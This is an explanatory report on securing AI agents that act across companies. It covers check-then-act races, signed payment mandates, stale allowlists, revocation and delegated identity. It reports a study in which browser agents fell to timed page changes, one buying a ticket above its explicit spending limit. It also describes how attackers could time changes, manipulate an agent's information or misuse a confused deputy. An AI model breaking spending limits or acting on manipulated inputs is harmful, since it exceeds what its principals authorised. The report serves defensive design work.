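Some changes altered the layout, for example by placing a subscription button where the link to an article had been. Others altered the data. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a plane ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding. The rest involved something that expired, such as a one-time password.

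Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases and the other three failed in nine, for a total of 125 failures out of 140. Those three passed all five layout cases because they selected a button by its entry in the page's code. The others clicked a position on the screen, where a different button might have appeared. However, selecting the right button didn't help when the price next to it had changed.

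Some of the cases set a high standard. On two real websites, an agent failed if the site had since updated the share price or Bitcoin price it reported. A person reading the price aloud would often fail the same test. The ticket case is more worrying because the agent broke an explicit spending limit.

As a defence, the researchers added software that recorded changes to the page while the model was planning. Just before each action, the software checked this record and, if anything relevant had changed, stopped the agent and alerted the user. They tested this on one of the ten agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the defence, the race succeeded in every case, and adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference. With the defence, the race never succeeded in 140 runs. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

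The score counted only whether a race succeeded, so the agent may still not have finished its work. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. An agent that stops too often would need supervision, which defeats much of the purpose of using an agent.

No agent in either study had to decide whether to accept another company's request, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often Alder would make a mistake. The studies do show that a race condition can occur while a language model is thinking, and that asking the model to be careful does little to prevent one.

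### Does a shorter gap stop an attacker?

The timing of accidental changes doesn't depend on when the agent checks or acts. If Birch might revoke its certificate at any time, halving the gap between the check and the action roughly halves the chance that the revocation falls inside it. Cutting the gap by 95%, as Lilienthal and Hong did, should prevent about 95% of such accidents.

An attacker who knows when the check happens can make the change immediately afterwards. The attack then only needs a gap longer than the attacker's reaction time, which can be very short for software. Shortening the gap therefore gives much less protection against this attacker than against accidental changes.

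Attackers who can't see the check have to guess. In the browser study, about 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the action. Jiang and colleagues calculated the chance of hitting this gap on the assumption that the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere within a certain range. The best possible guess then succeeds with a probability of:

length of the gap ÷ length of the range

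If planning times vary over a range of five seconds, as the researchers estimated for their agent, the formula gives a success rate of 0.13 ÷ 5, or 2.6%. The actual rate was lower. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the attacker always chose the same moment, and in 3 of 1,000 when the attacker chose at random. The formula assumes that planning times stay within a fixed range, but the researchers note that real planning times do not.

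A success rate of 0.2% is low for one attempt, but an attacker may get many. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Alder would have to notice the failed attempts and block the sender well before the thousandth.

A dishonest peer also has advantages that the attackers in this test lacked. If Birch hosts its own card, it can see when Alder's agent fetches the card. A2A also lets a client follow the state of its task, which may show Birch how far Alder's agent has got. If Alder's agent asks a question before it acts, Birch can lengthen the gap between the check and the action by delaying its answer. Alder should shorten that gap where it can, but shouldn't rely on Birch being unable to guess the right moment.

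### Four ways to repair the gap

The simplest fix is to check again right before acting. Alder's agent repeats any lookup whose answer could make it refuse, then changes the booking. This requires one more set of lookups and still leaves a small gap between the last lookup and the change.

Combining the check and the action into one atomic step, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through it, removes that gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a condition, and refuse the action if the condition no longer holds. Alder's booking system could do the same. The agent would ask it to move the delivery only if Birch is still on the allowlist and the order is still at version 3, and the system would test both conditions and make the change in one operation.

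This works for records that Alder controls, but the certificate authority keeps the revocation record, and Alder can't lock that record while it changes a booking. When the facts belong to several organisations, usually no system can update or lock them all at once. Alder can make the test of its own records atomic with the booking change and check the others as late as possible.

Another fix is to tie an approval to a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact content approved. Suppose a manager approves an order for 400 brackets to go to Alder's second warehouse, and the approval is tied to the order's hash. The agent calculates the hash again before it acts, and if anyone has changed the destination, the two hashes won't match. If the manager had approved only "order 4471", the approval would still have applied after the destination changed.

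The fingerprint covers only what is in the order. If Alder ends its contract with Birch in the meantime, the order and its fingerprint stay the same, so Alder still has to check Birch's status.

An approval can also be limited to one use, so that a second copy of the agent, or a thief who has copied the approval, can't use it again. The system must, in a single step, check that the approval is unused and mark it as used. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check before the system marks the approval as used.

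### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses several of these repairs. It lets an agent buy something on a person's behalf using signed permissions called mandates. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes after the person has left. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, further work on the standard will take place at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

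AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates open mandates, which set limits on a future purchase, from closed mandates, which authorize one specific purchase. Suppose Alder's agent has to buy 400 brackets from Birch while its manager is away.

1. The manager approves a pair of open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. One sets limits on the goods and the other on the payment, say 400 brackets from Birch for at most $5,000. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
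2. Alder's agent puts together an order. Birch signs a checkout, which is a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent creates two closed mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Each contains the hash of Birch's signed checkout, and the agent signs both.
4. Birch checks the signatures and the manager's limits on the goods, and compares the hash with its latest checkout. The company that provides the means of payment checks the payment mandates in a similar way.

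If the price changes after the agent has signed, Birch must produce a new checkout with a different hash. The closed mandates no longer match, so Birch must reject the purchase. Birch compares the hash with its latest checkout, so it rechecks the order at the moment of action. Ordinary code must make these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of Birch's side. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

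The rules against using a mandate twice are less strict. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires whoever verifies a mandate to return a signed receipt. After a successful purchase, the agent narrows what the open mandate still allows, often to nothing. The agent must not use the same open mandate for an overlapping purchase unless a receipt shows that the first one failed. Payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so they can follow the protocol without checking for them.

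This places much of the responsibility on the buyer's agent, even though developers using AP2 are supposed to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests reducing the risk by having ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it. This should help if someone misleads the language model, but it wouldn't stop a company that deliberately runs a dishonest agent, because that company also controls the code.

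A hash also can't correct a bad choice the agent made before signing. If a false catalogue entry leads Alder's agent to order the wrong brackets, the hash will protect the wrong order from later changes. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase is what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used.

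### When two requests use the same approval

A seller can receive the same mandate twice without any attacker, because agents often resend a request that gets no answer and several copies of an agent may work in parallel. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They compared four versions of a program that checks AP2 mandates before a purchase goes through.

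| What the program checks | Same mandate used again for the same purchase | Mandate redirected to another task or seller |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also the task, agent and seller | Accepted | Blocked |
| Also whether someone has used it | Blocked | Accepted |
| All of these | Blocked | Blocked |

Each added check stops a different misuse. A rule against using a mandate twice doesn't catch a thief who redirects an unused one to another seller. Comparing the task, agent and seller catches that, but it doesn't catch a repeated request, because all three details are still correct.

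Each mandate contains a unique number so that it can be used only once. The program looks for the number in a shared register and, if it isn't there, records it in the same operation. If two copies of the mandate arrive together, the program therefore accepts only one. The register can delete the number after a set period, such as 60 seconds, because by then the program rejects the mandate as too old. This keeps the register small even when there are many purchases.

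With all the checks, the program blocked every simulated attack and rejected no legitimate requests. The version that checked only the signature and expiry blocked no attacks. These results follow almost directly from the design, since a program that doesn't check for a second use can't block one. They show which check is needed to block each kind of misuse, but not how often such misuse occurs in real payments.

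The more informative result is that the full check took about 3.7 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second, including one millisecond for the register. Companies therefore have little reason to leave the register out to save time. However, Lan and colleagues assume that the register always gives every part of the system the same answer. If Birch ran two servers with separate registers, the same mandate might pass once on each.

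The study's description of AP2 is partly out of date. Aviv and colleagues report that it examined version 0.1 and that version 0.2 added defences against reuse. But a payment company that chooses not to reject overlapping mandates would still rely on the buyer's agent to prevent them.

Ordinary login software can have a similar weakness. In a common form of OAuth login, a program receives a short-lived code and exchanges it for an access token. The code should work only once, but a 2026 security advisory reported that one OAuth library could redeem the same code twice. This fault matters most if someone has copied the code, because the thief and the rightful program could then both obtain tokens. A company that follows the right protocol can therefore still be exposed by a flaw in its library.

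### All four repairs in one proposal

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) combines the four repairs in a design for payments by people, organisations and agents. Its authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells related products, and they present no measurements of how well the design works.

An agent can propose a payment but has no direct access to the money. Ordinary software puts the proposal into a standard form and calculates its hash, which covers details such as the payer, destination, amount and fees. It then checks the agent's authority and sets aside part of the spending limit. If a person has to approve the payment, the software repeats its checks afterwards. It then issues a single-use credential for that payment only, which expires within seconds or minutes.

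The program that sends the payment recalculates the hash from the actual instruction. It may proceed only if ten conditions hold, including current authority, a matching hash and an unused credential. In one of the paper's examples, a finance director starts a $60,000 transfer that needs a second person's approval. If someone changes the recipient's bank account after the first approval, the hash changes, and both people have to approve the new version.

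Reserving part of the limit for each request also prevents races between simultaneous requests. Suppose an agent has $5,000 left to spend this month and makes two payment requests of $4,000 each at the same time. If the software only read the balance for each request, it could approve both. Instead, the first request reserves $4,000, and the second fails because only $1,000 remains. Alder could use the same method for warehouse space, so that it doesn't assign the last free bay to two deliveries.

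The design also covers a payment that gets no reply. The money may already have moved, so the software has to check what happened before it tries again. Alder's agent needs a similar rule for the carrier. If it treats no reply as a failure and resends the request, it may pay for two lorries.

Some of the gap between check and action is deliberate. For a small, reversible payment to a known recipient, the software may rely on a recent signed record of who still has authority, but it has to ask the source directly if the recipient is new or the payment is large. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that a revocation can go unnoticed until the older record reaches its age limit. Alder might accept that risk when it moves brackets between its own warehouses, because it can easily bring them back, but it should make a fresh check just before it releases them to anyone else.

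## How long does an outdated allowlist keep letting agents in?

A stale answer is already wrong when the agent reads it, whereas in a race the answer becomes wrong afterward. Checking again just before acting prevents many races, but it won't help if the agent reads the same outdated copy twice. If Alder ends its contract with Birch, how long Birch keeps its access depends on the maximum age Alder allows for its copies.

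### Why agents rely on copies

Stored copies save time, remain available during outages, and keep many requests from reaching the original source. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, used to run a service that browsers could query to check whether a certificate was still valid. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) reports that the service received about twelve billion requests a day.

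The A2A Project recommends standard HTTP caching for agent cards. The server states how many seconds a client may reuse the card and gives the card a version label. When that time is up, the client sends the label back, and the server sends the card again only if it has changed. If the server states no time, the client may choose a reasonable default.

Recommended and default cache times for agent cards vary. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* suggests that publishers allow an hour. Zeph (2026), an open-source A2A client, uses five minutes in its example, and *a2a-rust 0.1.0* defaults to five minutes. The client *a2a-protocol-client 0.4.1* keeps the last card and checks with the server whether it has changed, which avoids downloading an unchanged card but still requires waiting for a reply.

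When a card in Zeph's store passes its time limit, the client downloads it again. If the download fails, the client returns an error instead of using the old card. But a developer can enter a card by hand, and Zeph then starts the time limit from that moment, however old the card's information is. No published study seems to have measured how old the cards and allowlists of working agents are, so default settings like Zeph's are the best available guide.

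Checking the signature doesn't reveal that a card is out of date either, because the signature stays valid on a stored copy. Suppose Alder moves its agent to a new address and later gives up the old one. A client with last year's card can verify the signature and then send its orders to whoever has the old address now. Even if Alder has changed its signing key, last year's card will pass the check until the client stops trusting the old key.

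### A removal that takes 75 minutes

If an agent relies on a token, and the token's issuer relies on a copy of the allowlist, the delay in updating the copy adds to the token's lifetime. In this invented case, Alder runs a server that issues access tokens to its partners' agents. The server copies the purchasing department's allowlist every 15 minutes, and each token lasts 60 minutes. Alder's agent checks the token but not the list.

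| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The token server copies the allowlist, and just afterwards purchasing removes Birch |
| 12:14 | Birch's agent asks for a token, and the server issues one because Birch is on its copy |
| 12:15 | The server makes a new copy and stops issuing tokens to Birch |
| 13:13 | Birch's agent asks to move a delivery, and Alder's agent accepts |
| 13:14 | The token expires |

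If Birch's agent had asked for its token a moment before 12:15, the token would have worked until almost 13:15. In general:

longest delay = refresh interval + token lifetime + copying delay

The copying delay is the time a change takes to get from the original list to the server. It is zero in the table, so the longest delay is 15 + 60 = 75 minutes. If purchasing's changes took five minutes to reach the database that the server copies, the longest delay would be 80 minutes.

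Birch would usually lose access sooner than that. If its agent asks for a new token only when the old one expires, and purchasing is equally likely to remove Birch at any moment, the next allowlist refresh comes an average of 7.5 minutes after the removal. The current token then has an average of 30 minutes left, so Birch keeps access for about 37.5 minutes. An agent that asked for a new token every minute or two would keep access for about 67 minutes on average.

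The formula covers only the time in which Birch can send requests. Alder's agent can finish a task it has already accepted without another token from Birch. If the carrier takes two hours to confirm the change that Birch requested at 13:13, Alder will redirect the goods at 15:13, more than three hours after it removed Birch. To prevent this, Alder has to check the allowlist again before the goods move, or cancel Birch's open tasks when it removes Birch.

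Alder can shorten the delay by refreshing the list more often or by issuing shorter tokens.

| Refresh interval | Token lifetime | Longest delay | List copies per day | Tokens per day for each partner agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 96 | 24 |
| 1 minute | 60 minutes | 61 minutes | 1,440 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 96 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 1,440 | 288 |

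Refreshing the list every minute takes 15 times as many copies and shortens the delay by only 14 minutes. Five-minute tokens shorten it by 55 minutes, but partners then depend much more on the token server. If it went down for ten minutes, about a sixth of the partners with 60-minute tokens would need a new one during the outage, compared with all of those with five-minute tokens. The server could cut the copying delay by reading purchasing's list directly, but it would then stop working whenever purchasing's system did.

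### Old permissions and new information

Even a short delay can do damage if someone relies on the removal immediately. Suppose Alder removes Birch and then adds the new carrier's collection code to a delivery record, expecting Birch to be unable to read it. A server with an older copy of the allowlist would still show Birch the code.

Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) call this the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*, their paper on the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube. The system handles millions of permission checks a second and keeps copies of its data in more than 30 places around the world. Using the latest data for every check would avoid the problem, but Pang and colleagues rejected this because the checks would be slow and would fail more often.

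Zanzibar instead uses consistency tokens, which Google calls zookies. In the paper's example, Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add to it. With invented times, the method works like this:

1. At 12:00:00, Alice removes Bob.
2. At 12:00:05, Charlie saves the new text. The document service first asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar answers from its latest data and returns a zookie that encodes the time, and the service stores the zookie with the text.
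3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie along with its question. Zanzibar must answer from data at least as recent as the zookie, and such data includes Bob's removal.

Zanzibar can use any copy that is recent enough, so it rarely needs a distant server. In a week of traffic from December 2018, checks with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer zookies. Zanzibar could usually answer the checks with older zookies from nearby copies, typically in about three milliseconds.

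The zookie stored with the new text doesn't stop Bob from briefly seeing the old text through an outdated copy, but this matters little because he could have read it before. Moving a delivery is different, because a former partner can do as much harm with last week's order as with a new one. Alder would have to tie the check to the removal itself. It could number the versions of its allowlist. If it removed Birch in version 42, its booking system would then reject any decision based on an earlier version. The booking system would have to receive the new number promptly, but one number is easier to distribute than a whole list.

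Like an atomic check, this works only for records that Alder controls. Google can order all changes because they are in one database system, but Alder can't require a certificate authority's answer to be at least as recent as a change in Alder's own records.

### What web browsers learned about revocation

Browsers have faced the same problem with website certificates for decades. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members issue certificates or make browsers, wrote in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) that a certificate represents "a point in time state of reality" and becomes less reliable as time passes.

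At first, each issuer published a list of the certificates it had revoked. Someone who visited many websites in a day might need lists from many issuers, and downloading them all daily took too much bandwidth. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, let a browser check a single certificate instead.

Browsers were slow to adopt OCSP, and issuers put little effort into their OCSP servers. When browsers did start sending requests, they often got no reply and proceeded as if the certificate were valid, a policy called soft-fail. Ristić considers soft-fail pointless against an active attacker, because someone who is using a revoked certificate and can interfere with the connection can block the request. Chrome turned OCSP off in 2012.

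The answers could also be days old. Issuers prepared them in advance, and the popular issuers that Ristić surveyed made them valid for about seven days, so a browser could check a stolen certificate and receive an answer from before the theft. Issuers can also be late to revoke a certificate. They have to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum admits that they don't consistently do so.

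OCSP also revealed to the issuer which websites a person visited. A website could avoid this by fetching the answer itself and attaching it to the connection. Under an option called Must-Staple, browsers were supposed to refuse a certificate without an attached answer, but Chrome and Safari never supported it. Let's Encrypt scheduled its OCSP service to close on 6 August 2025 and cited privacy as the main reason in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate issuer, delayed the same step until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

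Revocation lists have since returned in a more compact form. Firefox now stores every revocation on the user's computer, which Mozilla says takes about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. Other browsers store only a small fraction of revocations.

The larger change has been to shorten certificate lifetimes. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers that voted in the Forum supported this in April 2025, and nobody opposed it. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. The Forum argues that browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably because they don't have to contact anyone to do so.

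Let's Encrypt went further in January 2026, when it made certificates that last 160 hours available to everyone (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). These certificates need no revocation information. A thief who steals the key can use it for less than a week, about as long as an old OCSP answer could have remained valid. Website owners must opt in, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these certificates the default, because not everyone can renew automatically.

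Agents benefit less than browsers from these changes. The program that Alder's agent uses to open web connections probably doesn't have Firefox's store of revocations, although Mozilla hopes other software will adopt the method. Let's Encrypt warned that shutting down its OCSP service might affect some non-browser software. No published test seems to show how common agent toolkits treat a revoked certificate, so Alder should test how its own agent handles one.

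The new limits also apply only to certificates that identify servers on the public internet. When Birch's agent calls Alder's with mutual TLS, it presents a client certificate. Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* (2025) announced a plan to stop issuing client certificates during 2026, so Birch may get one from a private authority, which could make it valid for years. Alder can refuse certificates that last longer than, say, a week, but it has to set that rule itself.

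### Status lists and pushed warnings

Some newer standards let a company withdraw a token before it expires. Alder's agent could already check each token with the token server as it arrives, but then every request would again depend on that server. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a way to check many tokens with one download. The IETF has approved the document, which was awaiting publication in November 2026.

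The issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits, where 0 means valid and 1 means invalid. It compresses the row, signs it and publishes it at an address included in the token. Alder's agent downloads the list, verifies the signature and looks up the bit at the token's position. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer can't tell which token the agent is checking, since the agent downloads the status of all of them.

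The list is a copy, so it can also be out of date. Suppose the token server publishes a new list every five minutes and tells agents to keep each one for five minutes. If Alder's agent downloads a list just before the server replaces it, the agent won't get the new one for almost another five minutes. A withdrawn token could then work for nearly ten minutes. Looker and colleagues also describe a stricter method for critical uses, in which the agent counts the five minutes from when the issuer signed the list, cutting the delay to about five minutes.

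In Alder's case, the token server would still take up to 15 minutes to detect that purchasing had removed Birch, and would then mark all of Birch's tokens as invalid. The longest delay would fall from 75 minutes to about 25, or 20 with the stricter method, and Alder could keep its 60-minute tokens.

With a status list, Alder's agent has to keep checking for changes. In the Shared Signals Framework, the organisation that knows about a change sends a message to those who rely on it. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, approved the framework as final in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines particular messages. Before then, companies that accepted each other's logins had no standard way to send security updates after a user logged in. According to Knowles (2025), in *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time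 security alerts*, sessions could remain exposed for days or weeks.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. If someone steals Birch's key, Birch can send a "credential change" message that identifies the revoked certificate. When Alder's purchasing department removes Birch, it can send a "session revoked" message to Alder's own token server and agent. The agent can then stop Birch's open tasks as well as refuse new ones. The standard covers "human or robotic users", which seems broad enough to include agents, but none of the eight events is specifically about a change to an agent's model or instructions.

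These messages can be late or get lost. Most of the standard's sample messages are dated 168 seconds after the event they report, which illustrates, though the samples are invented, that even a pushed warning takes some time. A broken connection is a bigger problem, because Alder can't tell it from a day on which nothing changed unless the two companies also exchange regular test messages. Alder should therefore keep its expiry times. A warning may end Birch's access within seconds or minutes, and the 75-minute limit still applies if no warning arrives.

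Products that support CAEP may not yet work together smoothly. A proposed interoperability profile is meant to narrow developers' options, but in September 2026 the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). There seems to be no published account of agents at different companies exchanging these warnings, so nobody can say how quickly the warnings arrive in practice.

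### What should an agent do when a lookup gets no answer?

If Alder's agent tries to download the status list and receives nothing, it can refuse Birch's request (failing closed) or proceed without the list (failing open).

The case for refusing is that an attacker may have caused the lookup to fail. A thief with Birch's revoked key wants Alder to miss the revocation, and blocking a lookup can be easier than forging an answer. If Alder's agent proceeds without an answer, the check works only when nobody is interfering with it. Looker and colleagues say a receiver should reject a token if any step of the status check fails.

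The argument for proceeding when a lookup goes unanswered is that most such failures are ordinary outages, and refusing would let another operator's outage disrupt Alder's service. Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, recalls that website owners didn't want their sites to depend on an OCSP server they didn't control. OCSP also caused major problems for Mac users. Ristić adds that attacks with stolen keys and certificates are seldom reported, but this is only weak evidence that proceeding is safe, since victims may not notice them.

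If Alder refuses partners whenever a lookup fails, each extra lookup makes it turn away honest partners more often. Suppose its four lookups each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All four work 0.999⁴ = 99.6% of the time, so Alder would refuse honest partners for about 35 hours a year. Refusal is practical for Google because Zanzibar is available more than 99.999% of the time, which Pang and colleagues translate into less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. Alder probably can't expect a supplier's web server to be that reliable.

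Alder can avoid much of this problem by reusing the last answer it received, up to a fixed age. Status lists support this because the issuer can set an expiry time. If the list expires an hour after the issuer signs it, Alder's agent can work through a 30-minute outage, provided its copy is recent enough. A thief who blocks the lookup gains at most an hour. When browsers proceeded without an answer, a thief could keep using a revoked certificate until it expired, possibly more than a year later.

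An agent can also often wait, which is harder for a browser that someone is using. Alder's agent could leave the task open, try the lookup again after ten minutes and ask someone to phone Birch if it still gets no answer. This would suit a delivery due next week. For a lorry already on the road, someone at Alder should decide in advance which mistake would be worse, and the agent should refuse at least when it would be handing the goods to an outsider.

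The agent also needs to distinguish a lookup that gets no response from one that returns a bad answer. AG2 advises developers not to retry when a card fails its signature check, because a forged or badly configured card will fail again. But AG2 raises the same type of error when the client can't download the key, so a developer who handled all these errors the same way would treat a brief outage as a forgery. The end of the error message shows which failure occurred.

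Short-lived credentials still depend on a working server, but only at renewal. Birch can protect itself against outages by renewing early. If its agent renews a 160-hour certificate halfway through its life, the issuer can be down for more than three days before the agent loses access. If the agent renews a 60-minute token after 50 minutes, it has ten minutes to spare. Encryption Consulting describes one such outage, a brief interruption to certificate issuance at Let's Encrypt in May 2026.

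### When a partner's domain gets a new owner

Refreshing a copy helps only if the original is correct. Suppose Birch changes its name, moves to a new web domain and stops paying for the old one, which a stranger then registers. Nobody tells Alder's purchasing department about the move, so the allowlist still contains the old domain.

The stranger can get a genuine certificate for the domain, publish a card there and sign it with a new key. If Alder's agent looks these up, every result will be current, and the domain will match the entry on the allowlist. Alder wouldn't detect the problem by refreshing its copy of the list more often. Most agent directories would also confirm the stranger, because they check only who controls the domain.

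Conversely, Birch may still hold a valid certificate for its old domain after the stranger takes it over, and could use that certificate to impersonate the new owner. The CA/Browser Forum lists expired domains among the reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. As with Alder's, the longest delay is the sum of two limits. Under the old rules, an issuer could rely on a check of the domain's ownership for up to 398 days and then issue a certificate for another 398, so someone could hold a valid certificate 796 days after the last check. From March 2029, the limits will be 10 and 47 days, or 57 in total.

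Let's Encrypt plans to cut the first of these delays from 30 days to 7 hours by 2028. None of these changes will protect Alder from the stranger, who controls the domain and so can pass a new check at any time.

The stranger doesn't have Birch's old private key, so their requests will fail if Alder's allowlist includes Birch's key as well as its domain. Alder then has to treat any new key as a possible change of owner and confirm it with someone at Birch before accepting it. This takes some work whenever Birch replaces its key. Companies that replace keys every week would need to sign each new key with a longer-lasting one that Alder already trusts.

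Alder can also give every entry an end date, perhaps a year ahead, and delete the entry unless someone in purchasing confirms that the company is still a partner. If Alder had listed only the domain, the stranger could still have access for up to a year. Nobody seems to have counted how many agent allowlists contain lapsed domains, and outsiders can't easily find out because companies keep these lists private. Each company can check its own list by looking up when each domain was last registered. If that date is later than the date the company approved the partner, someone else may own the domain now.

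## Which standards are proposed for agent identity and delegated authority?

An up-to-date, accurate allowlist can confirm that Alder deals with the company whose agent is calling, but that agent may be acting for someone else. If a transport firm's agent asks Alder to move Birch's parts, the firm's login doesn't show whether anyone at Birch agreed to the move.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. A user with no right to change that file told the compiler to save output under its name, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not whether the user could.

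An agent with broad permissions can make the same mistake. In this hypothetical chain, Cedar is a transport firm that works for several of Alder's suppliers. Each company identifies callers by their API keys.

| Step | Request | Whom the receiver can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch's shipping manager logs in and asks Birch's agent to move order 4471 | The manager |
| 2 | Birch's agent passes the job to Cedar's agent | Birch |
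| 3 | Cedar's agent asks Alder's agent to change the booking | Cedar |

By the third step, Alder can no longer see the manager. Because it can't tell Cedar's clients apart, it has to let Cedar move deliveries for all of them. If another client persuades Cedar's agent to move Birch's parts, Alder will receive a genuine request from a permitted caller.

The manager could instead share their own password with Cedar's agent, but Alder would then see only the manager, not the two agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from 27 August 2026, warns that people commonly share their credentials with agents this way, which makes it hard to establish who did what. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

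*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, cites an industry figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

### Keeping the user visible

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program swap one token for another that suits the next step. The new token can name both the person whose authority it carries and the program using it. If all three companies trusted one token server, the chain would work like this:

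1. The manager approves the job. The server gives Birch's agent a token that names the manager as the subject and Birch's agent as the actor, for use only at Cedar.
2. Birch's agent sends the job and the token to Cedar's agent.
3. Cedar's agent presents that token to the server, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for one it can use at Alder.
4. The server checks both, issues a new token, and Cedar's agent sends it to Alder.

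Without its dates and signature, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "manager@birch.example",
  "aud": "deliveries.alder.example",
  "scope": "move:order-4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent.cedar.example",
    "act": { "sub": "agent.birch.example" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies the manager, and `aud` names the only service that should accept the token. The outer layer of the `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent now making the request, and the inner layer identifies the agent that had the job before.

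Alder's agent looks up the token server's public key, verifies the signature and expiry date, and confirms that the token is addressed to Alder. It can then apply a rule such as "Cedar may move Birch's deliveries only for Birch's shipping manager". RFC 8693 requires receivers to base this decision on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. Alder can record that Birch's agent was involved, but the standard provides no way to check that agent's part in the chain.

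Each step should also narrow the permissions.

| Holder | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The manager | Change any of Birch's orders |
| Birch's agent | Move any of this week's deliveries to Alder |
| Cedar's agent | Move order 4471 to Alder's second warehouse within ten minutes |

If someone deceives Cedar's agent while it holds this token, they can misuse the token for at most one delivery, and only to a warehouse that Alder owns. If permissions could grow along the chain, the manager's approval of one delivery might authorize changes to every order. Otsuka and colleagues therefore define delegation by the rule that each step may only reduce what the next agent can do. RFC 8693 doesn't enforce this rule. The token server chooses the new token's permissions, so a badly configured server could widen them.

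The three companies are also unlikely to share a token server. An IETF draft on identity chaining addresses this with two exchanges. Cedar's agent first swaps its token at Cedar's server for a signed statement addressed to Alder's server. It then presents the statement to Alder's server, which issues its own token. Alder's server must already trust Cedar's server. Unless Alder also receives something signed by Birch, it has to rely on Cedar's claim that the manager approved the job. Signed payment mandates avoid this problem by letting the seller check the buyer's own signature.

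### Which program is calling?

An actor claim is useful only if the token server has correctly identified the agent. The main proposals for identifying agents treat each one as a workload, a running piece of software such as one copy of a program in a data centre.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that companies already use for ordinary software. It gives each workload, or running program, an identifier such as `spiffe://birch.example/shipping-agent`. Here `birch.example` is the trust domain, whose operator vouches for everything inside it. Software in that domain checks the program and its surroundings against the operator's rules and, if they match, issues a short-lived certificate or token. To verify this credential, Alder must get the current public keys for Birch's trust domain from a source it trusts.

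The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing a more general version. Its design adds a way to prove identity inside each request, which helps when mutual TLS isn't enough. A company's gateway often ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, so the agent behind it no longer sees the caller's certificate. With WIMSE's proof tokens:

1. Birch's system issues its agent an identity token containing the agent's identifier and public key.
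2. For each request, the agent signs a short proof with its private key. The proof names the intended receiver and contains an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the identity token.
3. Alder verifies both signatures and the expiry time, and checks that it hasn't seen the number before.

A thief who copies the request can't reuse it at another company, or at Alder if Alder keeps a record of used numbers. The proof can also include a fingerprint of the token that carries the user's permission, so a thief can't use that proof with a different token.

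SPIFFE is in production use, but WIMSE is less advanced. API Evangelist reports that the WIMSE group's architecture draft had gone through eight revisions since April 2024 and that none of the group's documents was a finished standard by September 2026. The group covers the identity of running software but not of people.

Workload identity doesn't show what a program will do. Otsuka and colleagues say it authenticates "the container and not the content", so it wouldn't catch the forged email in the earlier example.

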